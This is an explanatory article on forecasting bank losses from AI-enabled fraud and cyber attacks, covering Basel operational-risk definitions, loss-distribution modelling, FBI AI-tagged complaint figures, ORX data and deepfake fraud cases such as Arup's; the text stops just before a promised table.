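# Forecasting Financial Losses from AI-Enabled Fraud and Cyber Attacks with Operational Risk Models

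## What is an operational risk model, and what is it being asked to forecast?

Banks use operational risk models to estimate how much money they may lose when their own processes, people or systems fail, or when an outside event such as a fraud or cyber attack hits them. These operational losses are separate from the losses a bank takes when borrowers default or markets fall. The usual model starts from a record of past losses. The modeller estimates how often losses happen and how large they tend to be, then combines the two into a range of possible totals for the coming year, with a probability for each. This is called the loss distribution approach (LDA). For some years supervisors let large banks use such models to set their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, under the advanced measurement approach (AMA), an option the international rules no longer offer.

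In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in the UK. Fortune (2024) reported that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside. On a group video call he saw what he took to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, but they were deepfakes, synthetic images and voices that imitate real people. He made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. Police believe that the fraudsters had made the whole meeting beforehand from public video clips, so the employee never interacted with anyone. The Hong Kong government's *LCQ9*, a June 2024 written reply to legislators,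 adds that the fraudsters ended the call on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message.

Before a bank can estimate next year's losses from AI-enabled fraud and cyber attacks, it has to decide what counts as a loss and whose losses to include.

### What counts, and who pays

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors, sets the international rules for bank capital. Its *Definitions and application* defines operational risk as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". This includes fines and legal settlements but excludes damage to reputation, so if customers leave a bank after an embarrassing fraud, the lost business does not count.

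The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Standardised approach* sorts these losses into seven event types. External fraud covers acts by outsiders who mean to defraud the bank, take its property or get round the law, including hacking damage and the theft of information. Business disruption and system failures covers breakdowns of hardware, software, telecommunications and utilities. A cyber attack that halts a bank's payments could go under either heading, and each bank is responsible for documenting its own criteria. The other five are internal fraud, which involves at least one insider; employment practices and workplace safety; clients, products and business practices, meaning failures of duty to customers and flawed products; damage to physical assets; and execution, delivery and process management, which is mostly errors in paperwork and processing.

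None of the seven Basel event types is specific to AI. A deepfake call and a forged letter both count as external fraud, and a bank's records need not distinguish them. Someone therefore has to label AI-enabled losses separately afterwards, meaning losses from fraud or cyber attacks in which the attacker used AI.

Banks can also lose money through their own AI systems, for example when a model steers customers into an unsuitable product or an automated process pays the same invoice twice. The Basel table classifies these losses separately, as "model errors" under clients, products and business practices or "model / system misoperation" under execution. The main subject here is criminals' use of AI, which is harder to forecast. A bank cannot test a criminal's system, count its decisions or switch it off, as it can with its own, and the criminal will change methods when the bank's defences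 improve.

Under the Basel rules, a bank's operational loss consists of charges to its own accounts, such as write-downs, settlements, legal fees and provisions. Arup's money passed through bank accounts, but Arup bore the loss, so the banks that carried out the 15 transfers had no operational loss to record unless they refunded Arup or paid a penalty. A new law on refunds can therefore turn customers' losses into bank losses even if criminals do nothing differently.

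Sometimes the bank itself is the victim. In January 2016 the Belgian bank Crelan (2016) announced that a fraud organised from abroad had cost it at most €70 million, with no effect on customers. The bank did not say how the criminals had done it, but Help Net Security's *Belgian bank Crelan loses €70 million to BEC scammers* reports that a Belgian newspaper identified the case as "CEO fraud", in which criminals pose as a senior executive to get staff to make a payment. Crelan's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2015* (2016), classifies the loss as external fraud and reports a group result of €40.6 million for the year, well below the maximum loss.

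A case like that is a small share of a whole economy's fraud losses. Hong Kong's largest single fraud in the first nine months of 2025 cost HK$145 million. Scammers used a deepfake to impersonate the victim's acquaintance and redirect transfers of virtual assets. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* (2025) puts all fraud losses for those months at HK$5.64 billion, so the largest case was under 3% of the total. A forecaster may therefore predict a territory's total losses fairly well and still be of little help to any one bank there.

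Recoveries complicate the count further. In March 2025 a victim in Singapore sent more than US$499,000 to scammers and became suspicious only when they asked for another US$1.4 million. The Singapore Police Force (2025) reported that police in Singapore and Hong Kong withheld or seized the full amount sent. The gross loss was about half a million dollars, and the net loss is zero once the victim has the money back. Basel rules call for the net figure in a bank's loss data, but let the bank deduct a recovery only after it has received the payment.

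### How often, how large, and how uneven

Frequency is the number of loss events in a period, usually a year, and severity is the size of a single loss. The two can move in opposite directions, as they recently did in Hong Kong. Police there recorded 2,731 phishing cases in 2024 and 1,093 in 2025, a fall of 60%, while the money lost doubled to HK$110 million, according to *Number of phishing cases drops in Hong Kong* (Wong, 2026). Average severity therefore rose about fivefold, from roughly HK$20,000 to roughly HK$100,000 a case. The higher figure is about US$13,000, which is below the €20,000 at which the Basel rules require a bank to record a loss. If a bank refunded a victim for a loss of that size, the event might never enter its loss database.

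Frequency and severity both depend on what one counts as an event. In November 2026 prosecutors in New York announced charges against three people whom they accuse of using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and steal about $129 million. The group targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, and the victims included a bank in Rhode Island, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). A modeller could count this as one very large event or as many mid-sized ones. Hong Kong police count as a single case a syndicate that used deepfakes in online dating to lure people in several parts of Asia into cryptocurrency investments. The case involved more than HK$360 million, according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ21*, a reply to legislators from December 2024. The yearly total is the same either way, but the frequency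 and severity that the modeller feeds into the model are different.

A loss distribution has a heavy tail when very large losses are common enough to dominate the total. Ma's *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts* describes a two-week police operation that uncovered 69 scams with losses of just over HK$214 million. In one scam, criminals posing as a chief executive got a senior director to transfer HK$134 million, 63% of the total. The other 68 averaged about HK$1.2 million. Statisticians usually model the largest losses in such data with the generalised Pareto distribution, which describes how far losses exceed a high threshold. Its tail index, ξ, measures how heavy the tail is, and the average loss is infinite when ξ is 1 or more.

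Heavy tails make forecasting hard because past losses can look mild for a long time. The Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving Impersonation Of Companies’ Senior Executives On WhatAapp* (2026) reports at least ten such cases in Singapore from January 2025 to February 2026, with losses of at least $13.5 million, or about $1.35 million a case. In October 2026, news came that a chief executive had sent $36.3 million after a WhatsApp call from someone posing as his chairman (IBTimes UK, *Scammers Posed as Chairman of Singapore-Based Firm and Tricked CEO*, 2026). That single loss is larger than the earlier ten combined, whether the sums are in Singapore or US dollars.

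Every model that learns from past losses relies on some version of stationarity, the assumption that future losses come from the same distribution as past ones. If Hong Kong's 2025 phishing rate had held, police would have recorded about 455 cases from January to May 2026, but they recorded 1,009, according to the Hong Kong government's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026). Over the same months, technology crime as a whole fell by 13.9% in cases and 17.1% in losses, so the assumption can fail in opposite directions for a single category and for the total.

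### Three different numbers

A hypothetical bank loses €2 million a year to 20 ordinary payment frauds of €100,000 each. It also has a 1-in-50 chance each year of a €70 million fraud, the size of the one Crelan suffered.

The expected yearly total is €2 million plus a fiftieth of €70 million, or €3.4 million. This average is the figure to use for a budget or an insurance premium, but the bank's actual loss in any year is either €2 million or €72 million.

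To judge whether the bank could survive, a supervisor wants to know the size of a rare extreme loss. The usual measure is value at risk (VaR), the level that the year's total loss will exceed only with a stated small probability. Capital rules used a probability of one in 1,000. At one in 100, this bank's VaR is €72 million, because it loses that amount in two years out of every 100 and any lower level would be exceeded in more than one year in 100.

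The added loss is the part of the total that would not have occurred without AI. Uplift is the increase attributed to AI in the number of attacks, their success rate or the damage they cause. Suppose that deepfakes double the chance of the big fraud to 1 in 25, which is an uplift of a factor of two in the number of attacks. The expected total rises to €4.8 million and the added loss is €1.4 million a year, but the VaR does not change. Now suppose instead that AI leaves the chance alone and doubles the size of the big fraud to €140 million. The expected total and the added loss are the same as in the first case, but the VaR rises to €142 million. A forecast of one of these three numbers can therefore be badly wrong if it is reported as another, even when the arithmetic is correct.

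Deloitte's widely quoted prediction can cause this kind of confusion. Deloitte opens with the Hong Kong call and predicts that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. It gave each of the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks an AI risk score and assumed a growth rate for each. The $40 billion is an expected total for the country, covering "banks and their customers". It is easy to misread as the loss caused by AI. Even the increase of nearly $28 billion would be the loss added by AI only if fraud would otherwise have stayed flat from 2023 to 2027, which few people would assume.

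Added loss is the hardest of the three to estimate because no one can observe the same year without AI. Crelan lost up to €70 million to impostors, by the newspaper's account, before deepfake video calls were a practical tool. The Singapore police describe scammers who needed only an executive's name and publicly available photos. In the New York case, the defendants allegedly used AI to mimic chief executives' voices and sometimes their faces, but one of them also played a lawyer on the phone, working from a handwritten script. Prosecutors did not need to establish how much of the $129 million was due to AI, and police statistics often can't show this either. Asked in July 2026 for the number of blackmail cases involving deepfakes, the Hong Kong government replied in *LCQ11* (2026) that police keep no such breakdown, because AI is "merely one of the tools" for committing the offence. Where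 counts do exist, such as the FBI's count of complaints that mention AI, they cover AI-tagged losses, meaning recorded losses whose reports mention AI whether or not it mattered to the outcome.

### When a forecast deserves belief

A credible forecast has to beat a simple baseline on data that the forecaster has not used. The simplest baseline assumes that next year's losses will equal this year's. Another is a trend forecast, which continues past growth without modelling individual losses. China Daily (2026) reports that Hong Kong's losses from all kinds of deception fell from HK$9.2 billion in 2024 to HK$8.1 billion in 2025, and that the number of cases fell for the first time after rising steadily since 2019. A forecast that 2025 would repeat 2024 would have been HK$1.1 billion too high, and a forecast of growth would have been further off. A complex model that uses data up to 2024 has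 to be more accurate than these baselines over several years to justify its complexity. Fitting the years up to 2024 well proves little, because a model with enough adjustable parts can fit almost any past data.

The forecast's stated ranges also have to contain the outcomes as often as the forecaster claims. If a bank publishes a 90% range every year, about nine outcomes in ten should land inside it. A decade of data gives at least a rough check on ranges for yearly totals, but almost no check on VaR. If a bank says its total will pass a certain level only once in 1,000 years, and the true rate is once in 100, it still has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without passing that level, and so of looking well calibrated.

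Finally, the forecast should not swing widely when a few data points change. By May 2024, Hong Kong police had recorded three deepfake fraud cases, with losses of HK$200,000, about HK$200 million (the Arup case) and nearly HK$4 million. The average loss is about HK$68 million, or about HK$2 million without Arup. The imaginary bank above has the same problem. The Basel rules require ten years of loss data, but if the chance of a big fraud is 1 in 50 each year, there is an 82% probability that ten years contain none. A modeller working from such a record would put the expected total at €2 million. With one big fraud in the record, the same method would give €9 million. The true figure is €3.4 million.

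## Can loss records show which losses involved AI?

So far, loss records can show little more than which reports mention AI. The FBI published its first count of AI-related complaints for 2025, and ORX, a consortium of banks that pool their loss data, has added an AI flag to its classification scheme. Neither the count nor the flag shows whether a loss would have happened without AI. A more basic problem is that the records omit some losses for reasons unrelated to AI, and those losses cannot be labelled.

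### Who records losses, and what they leave out

ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data* (2026) covers 79 banks and draws on a database of 1,292,110 events with €674 billion in gross losses, or about €520,000 per event. The average is high partly because members report only events of €20,000 or more and because the database includes fines and legal settlements, which can reach billions.

The reporting threshold matters a lot for fraud. UK payment fraud came to £1.28 billion across 4.06 million cases in 2025, according to Payment Expert's *UK Finance* (2026). That is about £315 a case. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts each defrauded card or account as a case, so a person with two defrauded cards counts twice. ORX's members around the world recorded only 34,445 external fraud events in 2024. If criminals mostly use AI to run many more small scams, a database with a €20,000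 threshold will miss most of the increase.

The largest US banks give the Federal Reserve a similar list every quarter on form FR Y-14Q. It shows each loss's gross amount, any recovery, the Basel event type, and the dates on which the loss happened, was discovered and was recorded in the accounts. The Fed uses the data in stress tests and keeps them confidential. Federal Reserve System researchers have used them, for example to study banks' own investment in AI, but outside forecasters can't check their forecasts against the data. Each bank also sets its own loss threshold, so anyone who combines data from several banks has to discard losses below the highest threshold.

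Commercial collections use public information instead. Advisen, a US insurance data company, built its cyber loss collection from sources such as breach notices, court filings and news reports, and ORX runs a comparable service called ORX News. These collections name the victims and often describe the method, which the pooled bank data do not, so they are a more natural place to look for AI involvement. But they miss losses that companies never make public, and many of the incidents they include have no loss amount.

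The public can also report losses directly. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes complaints online from people and businesses, with no minimum amount. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) runs Consumer Sentinel, a database of fraud reports from consumers, many of whom lost nothing. A victim can report to both, so adding the two totals could count some losses twice. Complaint data especially understate losses from cyber attacks on companies. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* lists 3,611 ransomware complaints with total losses of only $32.3 million, an average of under $9,000 each. The FBI calls this figure artificially low because it normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and outside repair work, some victims give no amount, and reports made directly to FBI field offices aren't counted.

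Even a well-recorded loss can be assigned to different years, depending on which date is used. If a criminal defrauds a bank in December 2025 and the bank notices in February and books the loss in April, the loss belongs to 2025 by date of occurrence and to 2026 by accounting date. Banks also keep adjusting old losses for years while lawsuits settle, so the latest year's total in a loss database often rises later. A forecaster who tests a model against last year's total is therefore using a figure that will change.

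Loss records also differ in how they treat recoveries. ORX and UK Finance publish gross losses, while the capital rules in BIS (2024) use net losses. The FBI's analysts use an "adjusted loss", which does not always prevent double counting. In 2025 the FBI received 10,516 complaints about cryptocurrency "recovery scams", in which criminals offer to recover a victim's stolen money for a fee. The $1.4 billion in losses from these complaints may include what the victims had lost in the earlier scam.

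### When a customer is tricked into paying

Countries divide these losses between banks and customers differently. In the United States, a bank must generally refund an electronic transfer that the customer did not authorise, but not one that the customer sent because a criminal lied. In Britain, since October 2024, banks have had to refund most individuals who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half.

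If a deepfake call persuades someone in the US to send £30,000, the customer bears the loss and may complain to the FBI. In Britain the two banks pay £15,000 each, about €17,000, so the loss falls below the €20,000 threshold at both and may never reach a pooled database. A £50,000 payment would appear there as two events of £25,000. The number of bank losses recorded for the same crime therefore depends on the amount and the law.

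UK Finance's totals are gross and cover both authorised and unauthorised fraud. They don't show who ultimately bore the losses, so UK Finance (2026) refers readers to a separate dataset, the payment regulator's reimbursement dashboard. IC3's totals have no comparable companion dataset.

### Bank losses fell while complaints rose

ORX reported that its member banks' gross losses totaled €13.8 billion in 2024, compared with an average of €23.8 billion over the previous five years. According to the 2026 edition, the total fell again in 2025 to a five-year low, but ORX's public summary gives no euro figure for that year.

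Most public fraud figures rose instead. Losses reported to the FBI rose 26% in 2025. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of fraudulent payments barely changed, so nearly all of the increase came from a higher average loss per payment. Payment fraud in the European Economic Area grew from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, the same year that ORX's total was so low, according to Banque de France's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025). Hong Kong is the exception among the public totals.

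| Record | Whose losses | Latest year | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORX | Member banks, all operational losses | 2025 | Lowest in five years |
| FBI | People and firms that complained online | 2025 | Up 26% |
| Central Bank of Ireland | Payments through Irish providers | 2025 | Up 27% |
| Payment Expert, from UK Finance data | UK cards and accounts | 2025 | Up 4% |
| Banque de France, from EBA and ECB data | Payments in the European Economic Area | 2024 | Up 20% |
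| Hong Kong police | Victims of all deception | 2025 | Down 12% |

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because most of ORX's total comes from losses other than external fraud. ORX attributes the 2024 fall largely to fewer losses from failures of duty to customers and from processing errors. External fraud has cost its members about €2.9 billion in a typical recent year, roughly a fifth of the 2024 total. If external fraud had doubled that year, the total would still have been some €7 billion below the earlier average. The fall is therefore very weak evidence that AI-enabled fraud is harmless to banks, and a rise would have been equally weak evidence that it is harmful. Similarly, the 2026 edition reports that the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled, but that figure gives no indication of criminal involvement.

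The external fraud line is the most relevant one, and it doesn't show much either. ORX members recorded a peak of 39,651 events in 2022 and 34,445 in 2024, a drop of 13%, while the money lost stayed fairly stable apart from a very bad 2020. Steve Bishop, ORX's research director, linked the high level of external fraud to cyber risk and said that the growing threat "is playing out in the loss data". That seems too strong when the number of events is below its peak and the amount lost is flat. Deepfakes and chatbots became widely available over those years, so if they were already adding a lot to banks' own losses above €20,000, one would expect some sign of it by 2024. It may be absent because customers were bearing the increase.

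### The FBI's first count of AI complaints

For 2025 the FBI tagged 22,364 complaints as AI-related, with losses of $893,346,472. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all reported losses. The tag is a "descriptor", a label that analysts or the system can add to a complaint on top of its crime type. The FBI defines it broadly, as applying when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence".

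| Crime type | AI-tagged complaints | AI-tagged loss | Share of all losses of that type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0m | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3m | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support scams | 574 | $19.5m | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance scams | 626 | $19.0m | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8m | 1.4% |
| Employment scams | 691 | $12.6m | 3.5% |
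| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | $10.3m | 4.8% |
| Copyright and counterfeit | 63 | $10.1m | 37.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1m | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9m | 2.4% |
| Ransomware | 16 | $0 | 0% |
| Fifteen other types | 3,004 | $36.1m | |
| In no listed type | 8,868 | $94.8m | |
| **All AI-tagged** | **22,364** | **$893.3m** | **4.3%** |

Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the $893 million in AI-tagged losses. Business email compromise, which covers CEO fraud and similar schemes with fake suppliers, is the type closest to the Arup case and accounts for about 3%. The five crime types that the FBI groups as cyber threats (ransomware, data breaches, malware, botnets and SIM swaps) account for about $6.3 million, or 0.7%. A forecast of AI-enabled cyber attacks that starts from the $893 million would therefore be based mostly on investment scams.

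The second-to-last row of the table is odd. Under the FBI's rules, every complaint has exactly one crime type, which must be chosen before the AI descriptor can be added. The rows should therefore add up to the total, but they fall short by 8,868 complaints and $94.8 million, and the FBI's notes on its data don't explain why. The FBI's figures for complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency don't match either. Its AI tables show 7,623 complaints and $658.7 million, while its cryptocurrency tables show 8,712 complaints and $741.6 million. Both differences are unexplained, and each is about a tenth of the dollar amount.

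The tag surely misses a great deal of AI use, because victims can report only what they noticed. A phishing email written by a chatbot looks like any other well-written email, and only 135 of 24,768 complaints about business email compromise carry the tag, about one in 180. Victims are less likely to mention AI when the fake is more convincing. In investment fraud, AI-tagged losses were $632 million, compared with more than $8 billion for all such scams, and the FBI concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

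The tag can also catch losses where criminals used no AI. Someone who puts money into a bogus "AI trading bot" will naturally mention AI in the complaint, even if the bot never existed and a person typed every message. Such cases could make up a sizeable part of the total, since so much of it is investment fraud paid in cryptocurrency. The copyright row is also suspicious, because 63 complaints account for 38% of that type's losses, and a complaint that someone used AI to copy the complainant's work would qualify for the tag.

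Some errors make the $893 million figure too high and others make it too low. Nobody knows the size of either, so the figure can't be treated as a minimum. It is probably far below the losses in which criminals used AI, but this is a judgement based on how scams work, and the FBI's data can't confirm it.

### From tagged loss to added loss

Even a perfect tag would not measure added loss. That needs two more numbers:

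added loss = total loss × share of it in which criminals used AI × part of that share that would not have occurred without AI

If criminals used AI in half of the $8.65 billion in reported investment fraud, and a quarter of those losses would not have occurred without it, AI added about $1.1 billion in losses, or 1.7 times the tagged amount. If they used AI in a tenth of the reported fraud, and a tenth of those losses depended on it, AI added about $86 million, or a seventh of the tagged amount. Both pairs of assumptions are invented, and the FBI's table is consistent with both.

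Comparing tagged with untagged complaints doesn't show how much AI adds to losses. AI-tagged investment complaints average about $145,000, about 24% more than the $117,000 or so for the others, but the two groups differ in other ways. A victim who had weeks of video calls with a fake celebrity has more reason to mention AI than one who clicked on an advertisement, and may well have lost more because the scam went on longer. People who lose large sums may also write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI. Isolating AI's effect would require comparing similar victims, some targeted by scammers using AI and some not, and complaint data don't allow that comparison.

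The comparison is even less reliable for business email compromise. The 135 tagged complaints average $224,000, nearly twice the $123,000 average for all complaints of this type. But the tagged losses total only $30.3 million, and a single loss as large as Arup's US$25.6 million would make up 85% of that.

There is also no trend to extrapolate yet. The FBI marks the AI descriptor as not captured in 2023 and 2024 in its tables for victims aged 60 and over, who account for $352.5 million of the AI-tagged losses. The first comparison will be possible when the 2026 figures come out, and part of any increase will come from people becoming quicker to suspect AI. A modeller could separate this effect from real growth in AI-enabled losses only if the FBI also re-read a sample of old complaints by the same criteria, or investigated a random sample of new ones for AI use whether or not the victim mentioned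 it.

### What ORX's AI flag covers

A bank's fraud team can investigate a case in ways that a victim cannot, so bank data may be more promising. ORX's classification scheme, the Reference Taxonomy, now has an "AI/ML" (machine learning) flag. According to Deloitte's *CTRL + Operational Risk*, banks can use it to mark any incident involving AI, whatever the event type. This includes deepfake fraud as well as a bank's own failures, such as Deloitte's example of a machine learning system that misclassifies transactions in regulatory reports and causes the bank to be penalized. A total of all flagged losses would therefore combine losses from criminals' use of AI with losses from banks' own AI failures. An analyst could separate the two by selecting only flagged events classed as external fraud, provided that ORX members applied the flag consistently.

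It is also unclear how much of this has reached the loss data. When ORX announced that it would add risk flags to its loss database, its examples were climate, cyber, resilience and third-party risk, but not AI. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025) introduced "Risk Theme Flags" in September 2025. ORX's *The power of a common language*, which describes the first round of data collected under the new scheme, calls the data "still partial". ORX has published no total for AI-flagged losses.

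European supervisors have made a similar choice. The European Banking Authority finalised its classification of loss events in August 2025. ORX's *EBA finalises new operational risk event taxonomy* (2025) lists a new cyber flag among the changes, but no AI flag. A loss from a deepfake call that involves no hacking might be flagged as neither cyber nor AI. A bank that wants to know its AI-enabled losses will probably have to go back through its case files, and most banks will find few cases above €20,000.

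### The Binance theft as a test

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigators described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only novelty and that the other steps needed no AI.

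Whether this is an AI loss depends on the rule. A complaint that mentions the tool would qualify under the FBI's rule, and the incident would qualify under ORX's flag because AI was involved. The incident is less clearly an AI-enabled loss, which requires the attacker to have used AI. Segal thought the new element was the victim's AI, and hijacking a tool could reasonably be seen either as using it or as closer to stealing a password.

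Added loss depends on whether the hackers could have got the money some other way. Segal's argument suggests that AI contributed little, but it doesn't settle the matter, because an attack might fail without its one AI step even if the other nine steps don't use AI. We would need to know how hard it would have been to replace the hijacked tool with, say, a bribed or deceived employee. The attackers had spent months on fake job interviews, which suggests that they had other routes in mind, though this is a guess.

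The Binance theft is about seven times the FBI's entire AI-tagged total of $893 million for 2025. If the next year's total were the same without Binance, including the theft would raise it to $7.2 billion, 88% of it from one event. A modeller would see an eightfold increase in AI losses caused by one classification decision.

The FBI's complaint total may not include the theft. In February 2025 the FBI announced that North Korea had stolen $1.5 billion from Bybit, another exchange. Only investment fraud, business email compromise and tech support scams have losses that large in the 2025 complaint data, and a hack of an exchange fits none of these categories. So the largest theft the FBI publicised that year is almost certainly missing from its $20.9 billion total.

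Collections of public loss reports sometimes include cryptocurrency thefts. Risk.net's series *Operational risk data*, which uses ORX News figures, reported in a headline that losses had ballooned after the Binance hack. But *Top 10 op risk losses for 2021 hog $15bn total* explains that Risk.net left two cryptocurrency thefts of more than $2 billion each out of its main summary of that year, even though ORX News had them in its tallies. Excluding them makes sense for measuring bank losses, but a series that includes them only sometimes can't be used to estimate the tail of the loss distribution.

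### Multipliers and surveys

Complaints cover only part of the losses, so some organisations scale up the reported figures. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group puts losses involving cryptocurrency at $80.7 billion and losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion. Each of the three estimates is 7.1 times the corresponding FBI figure, so the group seems to have used a single multiplier.

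This assumes that victims of AI fraud fail to report at the same rate as other victims, but the FBI's data contain no evidence for that. The AI figure also carries over every problem with the tag, multiplied by seven. Every AI-tagged complaint is already in the FBI's total, so beSpacific is wrong to describe the $6.3 billion as having "added another" amount to the losses.

Definitions can inflate a total just as much. In one industry survey, fraud cost $5.47 for every dollar stolen. Figures like this add costs such as staff time, investigations, fees and replacement goods to the money taken. A company deciding how much to spend on prevention should include these costs, but a bank doesn't record all of them as operational losses. The Basel rules, for instance, exclude the cost of upgrading its systems afterwards. Multiplying the FBI's AI-tagged losses by 5.47 gives $4.9 billion, and also applying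 the 7.1 multiplier gives almost $35 billion, although the amount of fraud hasn't changed.

A few exaggerated answers can also distort the surveys behind such figures. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), by Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, gives the example of a survey of 1,000 people meant to represent 200 million. Each respondent stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. In most of the surveys they examined, a few of the largest answers made up most of the total. The errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a negative loss to offset an exaggerated one.

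By the same arithmetic, a single respondent who claimed to have lost $4,467 to an AI scam would produce the FBI's entire AI-tagged total. Discarding the largest answers would limit this effect, but it would also remove much of the money the survey was supposed to measure, because losses are heavy-tailed and some of the largest answers are true.

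## How does a frequency and severity model produce a forecast?

In the loss distribution approach, the modeller fits one probability distribution to the number of losses and another to their size. A computer then draws from both distributions many thousands of times and adds up the losses in each simulated year. Actuaries have long used the same method for insurance claims.

### From a loss record to a forecast

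The modeller first sorts the losses into cells, groups of losses similar enough to share one distribution. Basel II, the version of the bank capital rules that allowed the AMA, had 56 cells, one for each combination of seven event types and eight business lines, such as external fraud in retail banking. Narrow cells keep unlike losses apart, but each has less data. Shevchenko (2008), in *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk*, points out that banks' own records covered so few years that many cells held few or no large losses.

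Next, the modeller chooses a distribution for the number of losses per year in each cell. This is usually the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate λ. The modeller estimates λ by averaging the yearly counts. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so a cell that averages 100 losses a year has a standard deviation of 10, and a year with 150 losses should almost never happen.

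Real counts often vary far more than a Poisson distribution predicts. Complaints to the FBI rose from 859,532 in 2024 to 1,008,597 in 2025, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026). A Poisson distribution with the 2024 count as its mean has a standard deviation of about 930, so the rise was about 160 standard deviations. Modellers can instead use the negative binomial distribution, which is equivalent to a Poisson distribution whose rate changes at random from year to year. It has a second parameter for the size of those changes, which takes many years of counts to estimate.

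Modellers most often describe the size of a loss with a lognormal distribution, in which the natural logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. Its shape depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithms. If σ is 2, a loss one standard deviation above the median on the log scale is 7.4 times the median, and a loss two standard deviations above is 55 times the median. Many modellers switch to the generalised Pareto distribution for the very largest losses.

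The modeller also has to allow for the small losses that fall below reporting thresholds. If a bank records 1,000 losses a year above its threshold, and the fitted distribution puts a quarter of all losses above it, the full rate is 4,000 a year. Shevchenko found that modellers who fit the distribution as if the record were complete typically underestimate capital by a lot. The recorded losses vary less than the full set, so the fitted σ is too small. The correction assumes that the missing losses follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, and Shevchenko advises extreme caution when a large share is missing. That caution would apply to AI-enabled scams if most of them fall below €20,000.

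The computer then simulates years. For a cell that averages three losses a year, it might draw two losses for the first year, of €40,000 and €310,000, for a total of €350,000. It might draw no losses for the second year and five for the third. The average of all the simulated totals is the expected yearly total. To find the VaR, the modeller sorts the totals. With 100,000 simulated years, the level exceeded once in 1,000 years is about the 100th-largest total. Shevchenko recommends simulating at least 100,000 years for this purpose. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (Shevchenko, 2010) describes faster numerical methods as virtually exact, so computing power does not limit these forecasts.

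Finally, the modeller adds up the losses across cells, which requires an assumption about whether large losses in different cells tend to occur in the same year. Under Basel II, a bank that couldn't justify its assumption had to add up the cells' VaRs, as though extreme losses hit every cell in the same year.

The average and the spread of the yearly total also have simple formulas. If N is the number of losses, X1, X2 and so on are their sizes, and S is the total, then:

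S = X1 + X2 + … + XN

E[S] = λE[X]

Var[S] = λE[X²]

For any count distribution, the variance of the total is E[N]Var[X] + Var[N]E[X]², where E is an average and Var is a variance, the square of the standard deviation. The first term comes from the varying size of losses and the second from their varying number. With Poisson counts, E[N] and Var[N] both equal λ, so the variance simplifies to λE[X²]. These formulas assume that losses are independent of one another and of their number, and that E[X²] is finite, which can fail when the tail is very heavy.

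### A worked example with the AI-tagged complaints

The FBI's AI-tagged complaints for 2025 are a flawed record of AI-enabled losses, but they include the count and total loss needed to try the formulas. λ is 22,364, and the average loss is $893,346,472 / 22,364, or about $39,946. Multiplying the two gives an expected total of $893 million, the same total the FBI reported. With one year of data, the model's expected total is therefore the same as the no-change baseline, and the model can only add an estimate of the range around it.

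The range depends on E[X²], which the FBI doesn't publish. Suppose that losses are lognormal with a σ of 2. For a lognormal distribution, E[X²] is e^(σ²) times the square of the average, here e⁴ or about 54.6 times. The standard deviation of the yearly total, as a share of its average, is then:

√(e⁴ / λ) = √(54.6 / 22,364) ≈ 4.9%

That is about $44 million, so in most simulated years the total would fall between roughly $850 million and $940 million.

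The value of 2 is illustrative but reasonable. The FBI reports that losses averaged $62,604 across 181,565 complaints involving cryptocurrency, and that 18,589 of them exceeded $100,000. A lognormal distribution with a σ of about 2.1 reproduces both the average and the share above $100,000. A σ of about 0.45 does too, but it would implausibly put nearly every loss between $23,000 and $140,000.

A shortcut for estimating the VaR uses an approximation that Shevchenko reviews. When single losses are heavy-tailed, a very bad year is usually an ordinary year plus one enormous loss. With 22,364 losses a year, the loss exceeded on average once in 1,000 years is the one that only one complaint in 22.4 million exceeds, or about $238 million. Adding it to an ordinary year's $893 million gives a 1-in-1,000 VaR of about $1.13 billion.

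### Why the range is too narrow

The 4.9% covers only chance variation, the luck of how many losses happen and how large they are when the distributions are known and fixed. A forecaster doesn't know the distributions. Changing σ while keeping the same average loss and the same number of complaints gives these results:

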